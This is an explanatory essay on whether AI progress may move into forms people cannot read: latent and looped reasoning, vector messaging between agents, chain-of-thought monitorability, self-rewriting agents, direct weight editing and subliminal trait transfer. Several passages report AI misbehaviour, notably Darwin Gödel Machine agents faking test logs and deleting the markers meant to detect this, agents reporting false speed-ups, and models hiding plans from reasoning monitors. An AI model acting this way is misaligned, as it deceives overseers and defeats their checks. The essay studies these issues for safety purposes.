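The model solved between 35 and 42 per cent of GSM8k problems with 32 passes, depending on how strictly answer format was graded, and none with one pass. A model trained to loop will do badly when it can't, so a fairer comparison is with a twin that Geiping and colleagues trained on the same data with a single pass. After 180 billion tokens of training, the looped model solved up to 10 per cent of the problems and its twin about 2 per cent, but the looped model also put each token through more than 16 times as many layers. The experiment is good evidence that extra computation helps and that a small model can provide it by looping, but we can't tell from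 it whether the same computation would have helped more as written reasoning.

OLMo-2, an ordinary model with twice as many weights and five times as much training text, solved up to 66 per cent. Geiping and colleagues had very limited computing time and a largely untested mix of training text, so the gap may not be due to the design. They see looping as an addition to written reasoning, not a substitute, and their model got its best GSM8k scores when it also wrote out its steps.

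Later looped models did better. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Its developers report that the models match ordinary ones of up to 12 billion weights on a wide range of benchmarks. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) trained the larger Ouro model with rewards for its latent steps as well as its answers. The model scored 26.7 per cent on AIME 2026, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, equivalent to eight of the usual 30 problems. An ordinary model with 4 billion weights scored 3.3 per cent, equivalent to one problem, after a standard form of reinforcement learning.

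The difference is hard to dismiss at that size, but it has more than one possible cause. Ouro runs its layers four times for every token, so it does much more computation than a standard model of the same size. The two models were also trained on different data.

### Agents that exchange vectors

Agents that work together usually send each other text. The sender has to write its message token by token, and the receiver has to turn it back into vectors. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) let one model pass its key-value cache to another instead. Both models read the same question. A small network converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use and adds it to the receiver's own cache, with a switch at each layer that can block the addition. The receiver then answers in text. Only the converter is trained, while the weights of the two models stay fixed.

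Fu and colleagues mostly used a very small receiver, with 0.6 billion weights, and paired it with three different senders. Across four sets of multiple-choice questions, sharing caches raised scores by 3 to 5 percentage points compared with sending text and was about 2.5 times as fast on average. In one pairing, the sender needed 1.3 seconds to write its message, while converting the cache took 0.09 seconds.

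One control experiment casts doubt on how much of the gain comes from communication. It used a copy of the receiver as the sender, so the sender had no knowledge that the receiver lacked. The average score over the four tests was 46.4 per cent, compared with 48.0 with a different sender and 42.6 with text messages. So about 70 per cent of the advantage over text remained even when the sender added no new knowledge. Part of that advantage probably came from the converter, which had trained on half a million examples, while the text version relied on prompts.

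*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that combines vector messages with latent reasoning and needs no training. In one set-up, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The first three each produce up to 80 vectors, the way Coconut does, and pass on their caches. Only the solver writes text. In another set-up, specialists in code, mathematics and science pass their work to a summariser.

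Zou and colleagues calculate that a vector could be up to 471 times as efficient as text in the largest model they tested, which had 14 billion weights. Across nine benchmarks, the measured gains in accuracy over agents that wrote to each other averaged 2.8 per cent in the first set-up and 4.6 per cent in the second, with some ties and losses. The calculation is based on how much text it would take to reproduce everything in the vectors, but an agent that only needs to know which equation to solve next doesn't need most of that information. Accuracy also stopped rising, or began to fall, beyond about 40 to 80 vectors.

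The gain in speed was larger, at about fourfold, but the teams that exchanged text were slow to begin with. On the 2024 AIME problems, a team based on an 8-billion-weight model took 2,808 seconds with text and 688 with vectors, while a single copy of the model using text took 421. The single copy scored 50 per cent, the text team 53 and the vector team 57. Compared with using a single copy, the simplest alternative, exchanging vectors therefore improved accuracy somewhat but took more time.

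Another small test favoured vector messages more strongly. In *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), agents that shared caches got 34 per cent of 65 questions exactly right, compared with 23 per cent for agents that shared text, a difference of seven questions. The vector messages averaged 279 megabytes, which is manageable on one machine but would be a heavy load for thousands of agents spread across a data centre.

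### What makes it hard to train

Ordinary language models learn quickly because the training text already exists, so a model can practise predicting every token in a passage at the same time. Coconut can't do this for its latent steps, because each vector is the input for the next. A stretch of six vectors takes seven passes through the model, and a stretch of 10,000 would take 10,001. These passes have to run one after another, however many chips are used.

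The difference is smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model tries problems and learns from its successes, because the model has to produce its attempts one token at a time anyway. But the usual algorithms work by making the tokens in successful attempts more probable. *SLPO* (2026) points out that a vector fed straight back into the model has no probability to raise, because the model never picked it from a list of options.

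*Latent-GRPO* (2026) found that one standard training algorithm was "fundamentally unstable" when applied directly to latent reasoning. Random exploration can push a vector into a region where the model has learned nothing useful. Training can also go wrong when several latent paths reach the right answer, because fitting them all at once damages the result. With some changes to the algorithm, training became stable and the model reasoned in far fewer steps than it did in text, so these problems look difficult but solvable.

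Looped models repeat layers within each token, so they can still process a whole passage in parallel. However, *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that when the model runs, every extra loop adds the delay of a full pass through the repeated layers, and a standard cache grows in proportion to the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues found that they could overwrite old cache entries with little effect on performance, so the extra memory use may be avoidable, but this doesn't remove the delay.

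Errors are also harder to diagnose when a model reasons in vectors. The first two large training runs by Geiping and colleagues failed. In one, the model ended up with practically the same vector for every token in a passage. In the other, it learned to ignore the output of its own loop, so 32 passes did no better than one. The researchers had to measure the vectors and vary the number of passes to discover this. Mistakes in a finished model's reasoning are also hard to find, because a researcher can't read through a series of vectors for the faulty step as she could with a written solution.

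Even a better method could have trouble displacing written reasoning. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a post that collects arguments on both sides, includes the argument that natural language may be a strong local optimum. Models already reason well in words, so a company might have to accept a long period of worse results before reasoning in vectors worked better. In favor of a transition, the post cites the information lost when a model reduces vectors to text and the growing importance of post-training.

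### What is known about the leading companies

The authors of *AI 2027* knew of no leading company that used latent reasoning in its best models in 2025. More recent evidence comes from Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, which proposes a way to measure how much work a model can do in sequence without passing through readable text. The measure counts the longest chain of basic arithmetic operations between one such text output and the next. For a standard model, it is roughly:

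depth = layers × (4 × log₂ of vector width + log₂ of text length + 17)

A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and room for 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. If it ran all its layers four times per token, the depth would be about 34,000. If it instead reasoned like Coconut for 1,000 steps, the depth would be 8.6 million.

Redwood Research puts the depth of every open model that reasons in text below 17,000, and finds that depth has not grown much in recent years. Outsiders can check the depth of an open model because the company behind it publishes its weights and design, but they can't check the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Redwood Research would be surprised if any of those had more than twice the depth of the deepest open model, but this is a guess, and it has asked the companies to disclose the figure.

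The measure would easily reveal a switch to Coconut-style reasoning. Smaller changes are more ambiguous. Kimi-K3, a recent open model, has more depth per layer than a standard design, which Redwood Research finds somewhat concerning. A looped model could be as deep as today's models, if it ran 60 layers twice instead of 120 layers once, or it could be several times as deep.

### Reasoning that stays in tokens but drifts

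Models can become harder to follow even if the company building them doesn't adopt latent reasoning. Today's chains of thought are readable largely because models first learn to predict human writing and keep using words in roughly the way people do. Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warn that further training could weaken this tendency.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a right answer regardless of how the model got there. That reward doesn't favour clear English, and earlier experiments found that language models trained on outcomes alone can drift away from it. Companies may also train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. The text might then look better but match less closely how the model reached its decision. Training only the final answers can also affect the reasoning somewhat, because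 the same weights produce both.

Rewarding only answers might produce reasoning that nobody can follow but that still contains the steps the model used, while rewarding the appearance of the reasoning might produce fluent English that leaves those steps out. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore measures legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) separately from coverage (whether it contains what a person would need to reach the same answer). A capable language model rates both, so they are easy to track from one model to the next. Redwood Research's depth measure would miss a loss of legibility, because it counts text as readable even if training has made it illegible in practice.

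A private language of this kind could not come close to the thousandfold gain described in *AI 2027*, because every token still carries at most about 17 bits, whatever it means to the model. If plain English used 4 of those 17 bits, a perfectly efficient code would make the reasoning about four times shorter, which could still tempt a company that pays for every token.

Redwood Research notes that OpenAI found the reasoning of its newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. The cause is unclear, though public evidence is consistent with a deeper design that does more computation between tokens.

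Korbak and colleagues want developers to test how well people and monitoring programs can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results and use them when deciding what to train and release. If training makes the reasoning harder to monitor, for instance, a company could go back to an earlier version of the model. If a company plans to adopt a new design that hides the reasoning, it should consider whether to go ahead, and it should explain its decision.

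The main argument for keeping models' reasoning readable is safety. Models that cheat or sabotage a task often state the plan in their reasoning, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". Readable reasoning also helps with ordinary research. It can show that a model failed a test because of a software bug, or passed because it had memorized the answer. A company that gave it up would lose an easy way to check whether its experiments were sound.

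They don't think companies should preserve readable reasoning in all circumstances. Training the reasoning directly might make models safer, and a firm promise never to do so would prevent companies from trying it. They also warn against relying too much on readable reasoning, since some harmful actions need little reasoning and a model might learn to conceal its plans.

### Whether unreadable reasoning is growing, and whether it pays

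The argument's second premise is that a growing share of AI's contribution takes forms that people can't read. All models do some reasoning that never appears in text, by passing vectors from layer to layer. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and a larger team measured how much models can do this way in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and prevented them from writing anything before their answers. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that would take a person roughly three minutes. This time horizon has doubled about every 373 days since 2019, though the true doubling time could be anywhere from 167 to 691 days.

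The amount of reasoning models can do without writing is rising quickly, and it could reach 25 minutes by 2030 if the trend continues. But a comparable figure for software tasks, on which models may write out their reasoning, doubled every 182 days. The two trends diverged after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the gains since then to written reasoning. If what models can do with writing quadruples each year while what they can do without it doubles, the unwritten part grows but its share falls, which is the opposite of what the second premise requires. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and it doesn't include Astra. It also counts reasoning as unwritten only when models write no steps, so it would miss reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text.

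Testing the third premise, that unreadable forms are more productive, would require two models of the same size that learn from the same data and use the same amount of computation, one reasoning in text and the other in vectors. Hao and colleagues came close to this with GPT-2, and written reasoning scored higher on mathematics, the least artificial of their three tasks. The looped models scored better but used extra computation, and the clearest benefit of vector messages was speed. None of these experiments tested whether latent reasoning makes a model better at AI research.

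All of them also used models far smaller than those that leading companies build, and the benefits could grow with size. In the models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch, wider vectors helped much more than extra layers on puzzles that require exploring several paths at once, and larger models have wider vectors. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues still doubt that a larger model would learn to use them this way through fine-tuning alone, because their models learned a shortcut even on the puzzle designed to reward parallel search. A company might have to build in latent reasoning from the start of pre-training, and it would have to pay for a large training run to find out whether that works.

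## Code, architectures and weights changed by machines

An AI that reasons in plain English can still produce code, designs or weights that people can't follow. Machines already change all three, mostly by having a language model propose a change and a program test it, then keeping the change if the result is good enough. The results with the clearest practical value so far are ordinary code that an engineer can read. Changes to weights are harder to understand, because a person can read everything that went into a change and still not know what it did.

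### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs and scores each candidate. In each round, AlphaEvolve takes an earlier program from a database and prompts a Gemini model to improve it, including other attempts and their scores in the prompt (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). The model outputs a diff that gives the exact lines to remove and their replacements. AlphaEvolve applies the diff, runs the new program and stores it with its scores, so that later attempts can start from it.

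AlphaEvolve gets most of its proposals from a fast model and occasional better ideas from a stronger, slower one. Evaluating a single candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, so the system can run easy tests first and drop the programs that fail them. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as a program's simplicity, which can steer the search toward readable code.

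One of the programs AlphaEvolve found is a rule for scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another program splits a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces more efficiently. It made one routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster and cut total training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the faster training is a small example of AI improving the process that produces it.

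If making a routine 23 per cent faster cuts total training time by only 1 per cent, the routine must take up about 5 per cent of that time, so even an infinitely fast version could save no more than 5 per cent. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as estimated, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of normal progress. The saving in labour may matter more. Google DeepMind says optimising such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

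Google DeepMind lists readability as an advantage of the scheduling rule because engineers can interpret, debug and predict it. AlphaEvolve also rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit in Verilog, a standard chip-design language, removing some unnecessary bits. The new version had to pass checks that it still did the same job. A year later, in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit design as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the company's next generation of AI chips.

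A counterintuitive circuit can still be readable. An engineer may be able to trace the signals through it and be surprised only by how well it works. She can also use it safely before she understands it, because she knows exactly what output it should give for every input. Few changes to a language model have such a precise specification.

People still put a lot of work into AlphaEvolve, much of it telling the system what they want. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that specialists spent many months discovering constraints they had left out and finding scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They would have had to do this however readable its code was.

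### Agents that rewrite their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from May 2025, is a coding agent that improves itself by rewriting its own code. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that gives the model its instructions and tools and handles failures. The DGM changes the harness, which is written in Python, but not the model's weights.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible, so the newer system uses tests instead. Each round begins by picking an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few descendants but giving every agent some chance. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new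 feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because weak versions sometimes have strong descendants.

Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a second experiment, its score on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new features included better editing tools, better handling of long inputs and a step in which the agent writes several solutions and compares them. An ordinary programmer could read and understand all of these. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese survey of self-improvement research, notes that human engineers keep making similar improvements to commercial agents.

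Most of the gain did not depend on the improver getting better. When Zhang and colleagues kept the improver fixed, the SWE-bench score still rose 19 points, to 39 per cent. Letting improved agents modify themselves added the other 11 points of the 30-point gain.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at modifying itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that coding scores don't match this ability well, so the highest-scoring agent may not be the best one to build on. The connection is weaker still outside programming, because an agent that gets better at reviewing papers doesn't automatically get better at editing code. The DGM scored close to zero on tasks such as paper review unless people adapted it by hand, according to *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* in The Decoder.

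Its successor, from Meta and several universities, can also rewrite the part of the program that decides how to make improvements. Its score at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an established baseline. It did about as well as the original DGM on Polyglot.

A fixed test also limits how far these agents can improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stops once an agent has learned everything the test can distinguish. This limit, too, does not depend on whether people can read the agent's code.

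The DGM's agents sometimes claimed to have run tests that they had never run, and produced fake logs showing that the code had passed. When Zhang and colleagues set the agents the goal of reducing these false claims, one agent removed the markers that the checking program used to detect them, and so got a good score without solving the problem. But this change was in the agent's code, so a person who compared the old and new versions could see exactly what it had removed.

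### AIDE² and its four levels

Weco, a start-up, announced the AIDE² system in July 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent writes and improves code for tasks with a measurable goal, such as making a GPU routine run faster. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code to make it more efficient at these tasks. Like the DGM, AIDE² changes only the harness, so its improvements are ordinary code.

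The system ran unsupervised for eight days and completed 100 rounds, at about two hours per round. It rejected roughly 90 per cent of the proposals and produced seven successively better versions. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the result beat an agent that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years, on three benchmarks that the system had not seen during the search. The engineers may have spent only part of those two years on tuning, so the speedup may be smaller than the roughly 90-fold difference in calendar time. Weco reported the result itself, and nobody had properly replicated it by late November.

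Weco took precautions against cheating, partly because the original agent had reported many false speed-ups on GPU tasks. The agents could see a public score, but a private score determined which version survived. Every version also had the same computing budget, so none could win by using more computation.

The company uses a four-level scale. At Level 0, an AI can run the improvement loop, but people would make faster progress by hand. At Level 1, the loop is a better investment than human work. At Level 2, the improved agent is also better at improving agents. At Level 3, progress keeps getting faster on the same budget, which is close to the growth condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

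Weco claims only Level 1. It tested for Level 2 by putting an improved agent in charge of the outer loop. That agent found improvements sooner, but the final result was no better. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* concludes that the agent's performance in this role "cannot be decisively distinguished" from that of a strong baseline, because both loops add noise and repeating the experiment would be too expensive. AIDE² is therefore good evidence that a machine can improve a research agent cheaply, but weak evidence that each improvement makes the next one easier.

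### Searching for new architectures

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents and tests designs for part of a language model. The researchers, mainly based in Shanghai, first published the paper in July 2025 under a bolder title, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. They compared their results with a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that human experts had not expected.

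Attention lets a model use information from earlier tokens. In a standard model, each token draws on every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation only doubles. People have invented several linear attention designs, including DeltaNet, which Xu and colleagues used as their baseline. Rivals such as Mamba2 have the same advantage.

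For each experiment, a language model read summaries of earlier designs and relevant notes from a collection based on about 100 papers written by people. It then wrote a short motivation for a new design and the code for it. After automatic checks that the idea was new and the code made sense, the system trained a tiny model with 20 million weights. Each design's score depended equally on how well the model predicted text, how well it did on benchmarks, and how highly another language model rated the design. The 50 best designs supplied material for later proposals.

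The system ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet. Xu and colleagues retested about 150 in models 17 times as large, counted 105 as state of the art and trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best of these five averaged 52.01 per cent over 14 benchmarks, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2. Its gain over DeltaNet was nearly three times as large as Mamba2's, but less than one percentage point.

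All five designs train more slowly than DeltaNet, processing 18 to 32 per cent fewer tokens per second, and they need 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. Every model trained on the same 15 billion tokens, so the new designs had more computing time. Given the same time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text, and the gap might have shrunk. One of the five also scored below Mamba2. The five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks that the search had used, but by only 0.29 on new ones. The best design predicted Wikipedia text clearly better than DeltaNet, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

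Xu and colleagues also found that the number of state-of-the-art designs grew almost linearly as the search went on. They take this as evidence that more computing reliably brings more discoveries. But the threshold for state of the art was fixed, so the count doesn't show whether each new design was better than the last.

Critics also objected to the presentation. In Jimmc414's Hacker News discussion, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, one commenter said that if the paper were a breakthrough on the level of AlphaGo, someone else would have made the comparison.

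This automatic search mostly recombined familiar parts, though it could have produced designs that no person would recognise. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the origin of each idea. It classified 52 per cent as coming from human papers, 38 per cent as coming from the system's analyses of its own experiments and 10 per cent as original. Among the best 105 designs, the original share was under 7 per cent. These designs relied heavily on gates and convolutions, both standard components, and rarely on exotic ones.

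Each design came with readable code and a written explanation. The explanation might be wrong about why the design works, because the system estimates a component's effect by comparing similar designs instead of removing the component and testing again. Even so, the system turned what the best designs had in common into a set of written rules and applied them to three other families of models, which gained 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. It could not have transferred these lessons without a description of what the designs shared.

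People also set the direction of the search. Some of the same researchers later built a broader system, ASI-Evolve. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* quotes one of them, Xu Weixian, as saying that the purpose and core ideas "are always proposed by humans".

### Readable lessons, unreadable weights

SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in June 2025, changes a model's weights. The model reads a new passage and writes study material, such as a list of facts that follow from the text. It can also suggest training settings, such as how many times to go over the material. An ordinary training program then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on what it wrote, and a test measures how much it has learned. A second loop rewards the model for writing material that leads to better test results.

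卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that after two rounds of this reinforcement learning, the share of correct answers about new passages rose from 32.7 to 47 per cent. On a set of reasoning puzzles, a small model's success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. Study material written by a model with 7 billion weights worked better than material from the much more capable GPT-4.1, perhaps because the smaller model had learned what helped it in particular.

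The method takes a lot of computation, since every piece of study material requires a round of fine-tuning and a test. Repeated updates can also erase things the model learned earlier. A person can read the study material but not the resulting change to the weights, so she could check every fact in the material without noticing that the model had lost an unrelated skill.

In an experiment where Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet tested more than 50 ideas and settled on a method that used about 2,400 examples, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*. Here too, a person could read the training data in a week or two but would have to test Opus to find out what it had learned.

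### Traits hidden in numbers

Sometimes a person can't tell from reading training data what effect it will have. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything else. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent afterwards. Lists from a model without the owl instruction didn't have this effect.

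When the number lists came from a model that had learned to give harmful answers, the student model sometimes gave harmful answers too, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Traits could also pass through program code and written reasoning about mathematics, both of which companies use as training data.

The effect depends on the two models having the same or very similar starting weights. A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose its preference for owls equals a, the number it writes equals a + b, and both weights start at 1. If the teacher's preference for owls rises to 1.2, it writes 2.2 instead of 2. A student that starts with the original weights is then trained to write 2.2. Training raises both of its weights to 1.1, because they contribute equally to the number. The student's preference for owls has therefore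 increased, although it has seen only numbers. A model with different starting weights might use them differently, so learning to write 2.2 could leave its preference for owls unchanged or even lower it.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the teacher has moved only slightly from the shared starting weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output can't move the student away from the teacher. In their experiments, traits usually didn't pass between models from different families, but they did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly had the same starting weights.

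A person can read every number in one of these lists and find nothing about owls or anything else suspicious, so checking the content doesn't help. The list affects the student model only through the way the model's weights happen to link numbers to animals, and a person would have to understand those weights to see what the list does.

This matters for the research loop because companies often train new models on text written by earlier models, sometimes from the same family. They could reduce the risk by generating the data with an unrelated model. The owl experiment shows that people can miss a change in a model even when they insist on readable training data. It doesn't suggest that hidden signals make a model better at AI research, or show that people would gain anything by giving up readability.

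### Editing weights directly

Until late 2026, machines had mostly changed weights by choosing the data or the training method. In November, researchers at MIT published a blog post describing how GPT-6 Astra had edited a small model's weights directly. It changed 0.016 per cent of them, which would be 160,000 in a model with a billion weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). Such a large gain from so few changes may mean the small model already had most of the ability and the edit made it usable.

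Two weeks later, a group from six American universities reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited itself. The group gave the model its own weights, some graded answers to practice problems and a Python workspace without working training tools. The model had at most 20 trial runs to see whether an edit helped, then submitted or withdrew it. It submitted three edits in eight sessions. The best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, another added 4 percentage points, and the third made no significant difference. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

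The Rio Times found no independent replication of the experiment. Every session began with the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, and the experiment doesn't show that successful self-editing makes a model better at editing itself again. The researchers want a person to approve every model produced this way.

*The Dawn of a New AI Paradigm*, a commentary on the MIT work in The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that a machine has no reason to do AI research like a human, by writing code and adjusting settings, when it could edit the weights directly. It predicts that the most capable models will eventually do so with no person in the loop. This is the purest form of the argument's third premise, that the unreadable method is also the better one. To support that premise, direct editing would have to improve a model more than ordinary training does for the same cost. The experiment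 doesn't establish this, because its large gain was for a small model that started at 7.9 per cent. Still, it is the closest any experiment has come to the kind of change the argument is about. A person can read the commands that carried out an edit, but would have to reverse-engineer the model to learn why changing those weights helped.

### Will programs still need source code?

Some programmers expect ordinary code to become unreadable as well. Languages such as Python exist because people find it hard to write a processor's instructions directly, so an AI that writes programs might not need them. Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* collects arguments on both sides, starting with a proposal by Stephen Cass, an editor at *IEEE Spectrum*. He asks whether AI could turn a request straight into an intermediate language, which a compiler would then translate for a particular processor.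 Programmers would maintain a program by changing the request, having the AI write a new program and testing that, rather than by reading the code. Cass accepts that such programs would be "inscrutable black boxes", but suggests dividing them into modules that people could test one by one.

Cost is another reason to give up readable code. Companies pay for every token their models process, and people have experimented with languages that use as few tokens as possible, whether or not humans can read them. If a program takes 1,000 tokens in Python and 700 in a compact language, writing it in the compact language costs about 30 per cent less. Training could also make code less readable. Chess and Go programs that at first imitated human players got much better by playing against themselves, and began to make moves that grandmasters struggled to explain. A model trained to write code that works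 and runs fast, instead of to imitate human code, could similarly lose human habits.

The proposals to have models write processor instructions directly and to have them use fewer tokens don't fit together very well. A single line of Python can correspond to dozens of processor instructions, so a model that wrote the instructions directly would often need more tokens. Programming languages designed for people are compact because people didn't want to write out those details.

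The most common objection on Slashdot is that a new language would start with no training data. Models learned to program largely from code that people wrote, along with comments, documentation and discussions about what went wrong. One commenter replies that compiling existing programs would provide any amount of machine code. But compiling usually removes the comments and most of the names, which tell a reader what each part is for. A model that has to change the program later could use that information as much as a person could.

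Unreadable code would also be harder to debug. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers still have to check AI-written code line by line, because it too often includes something that doesn't work. They couldn't do this with unreadable code, and hidden security flaws would be harder to find. Having an AI rewrite the whole program could make matters worse. Unlike a compiler, which gives the same result every time it translates the same source code, a language model may write a different program each time, with different mistakes, so every new version would need complete testing.

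Machine code for one kind of processor doesn't run on another, so Cass prefers an intermediate language. Programmers' tools are another obstacle, because editors, version histories and code review all rely on text. Nearly every widely used language can still be written in the simplest text editor, decades after better alternatives appeared. Andrea Griffiths of GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, has seen several attempts at a language designed for AI, but none that is widely used. She thinks AI may instead make existing languages easier to use, especially those that catch mistakes automatically.

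If code becomes unreadable, it will probably happen first in small, performance-critical pieces that few people read today. AlphaEvolve has already worked on low-level GPU instructions that compilers normally produce and engineers rarely edit, making one implementation of attention up to 32.5 per cent faster. Mistakes in such code are relatively easy to catch because the faster version should give the same output as the slower one. People and machines would both lose more by giving up readable source code in a large program whose purpose keeps changing.

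### Where the gains have come from

People could read nearly all the code and designs that these systems produced, but they have probably read very little of either. At half an hour per design, reading everything from the architecture search would take a person about 22 working weeks. Most of those designs were failures or near-duplicates, so people miss little by not reading them. The changes to weights are the only ones here that people can't understand by reading them.

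Most of the gains that have reached a company's data centres and main training runs came from changes to code. Changes to weights have raised some scores by much more than 1 per cent, but mainly in small models and on narrow tests. A 40-point gain on a mathematics test can't be compared directly with a 1 per cent cut in Gemini's training time, which saves a very large amount of computing. Researchers have also had far more practice getting AI to write code than to edit weights, so the comparison may change.

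People have been able to direct ordinary training because they could read the code and data and test the resulting model. If machines edited models directly, people would lose this ability only if the commands and tests no longer gave them enough information to decide what to try next.

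## What it takes to reverse-engineer an unreadable change

The argument's fourth premise is that people can follow an unreadable change only by reverse-engineering it, which takes longer than making the change. Researchers have tried this since the 1990s, first on an electronic circuit that no person designed and later on trained networks. Complete explanations have been rare and slow to produce. Partial ones have sometimes been enough to answer the question that mattered, and the newest tools produce them with little effort.

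### A circuit that nobody designed

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment that Thompson first reported in 1996. He used a computer to evolve a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 for the other. The circuit ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of small cells that software can rewire. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and 1,800 bits in total specified what each cell did and which neighbours it took input from.

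The circuit had no clock or outside components to measure time with. Each cell reacts in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the task was impossible.

The computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The computer made the other 49 by combining high-scoring strings and flipping two or three bits at random. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts for both tones. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, while Thompson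 worked on another project.

To see which cells mattered, Thompson locked them to constant values one at a time and kept each lock that made no difference. Only 32 cells were left unlocked. A few of these had no wired path to the output, yet locking one of them badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears on a wiring diagram.

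Human engineers avoid such effects by dividing a circuit into parts and restricting how the parts interact, because otherwise they couldn't predict what it would do. The breeding program had no such restriction, and Thompson thinks its circuit used significantly less silicon than a person would have needed. But the circuit came to depend on conditions the test never varied. When he moved the best circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent, and it made mistakes if the chip was much hotter or colder than it had been during breeding. Another 100 generations produced a circuit that worked perfectly in the new position.

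Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to find out how the circuit worked. They began by treating the cells as ordinary logic gates, which gave them a diagram with three parts. While the input was high, the whole circuit settled into a fixed state. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, it produced the correct output for the pulse that had just ended, whether it had lasted 50 or 500 microseconds. The puzzle was how the circuit had recorded the pulse's length when nothing in it appeared to be changing.

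The researchers measured power consumption, tapped internal signals and built a detector for very short pulses, but found no hidden activity. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips. The length of the pulse must therefore have left a trace in some physical property of the original chip. They guessed that stray electric charge was slowly building up or draining away, but couldn't confirm it.

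They did work out that when the pulse ends, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length. The other two parts turn the oscillation into a steady output. The timing has to be very precise, and the unconnected cells lie on or next to the path of these signals, where they affect the delays.

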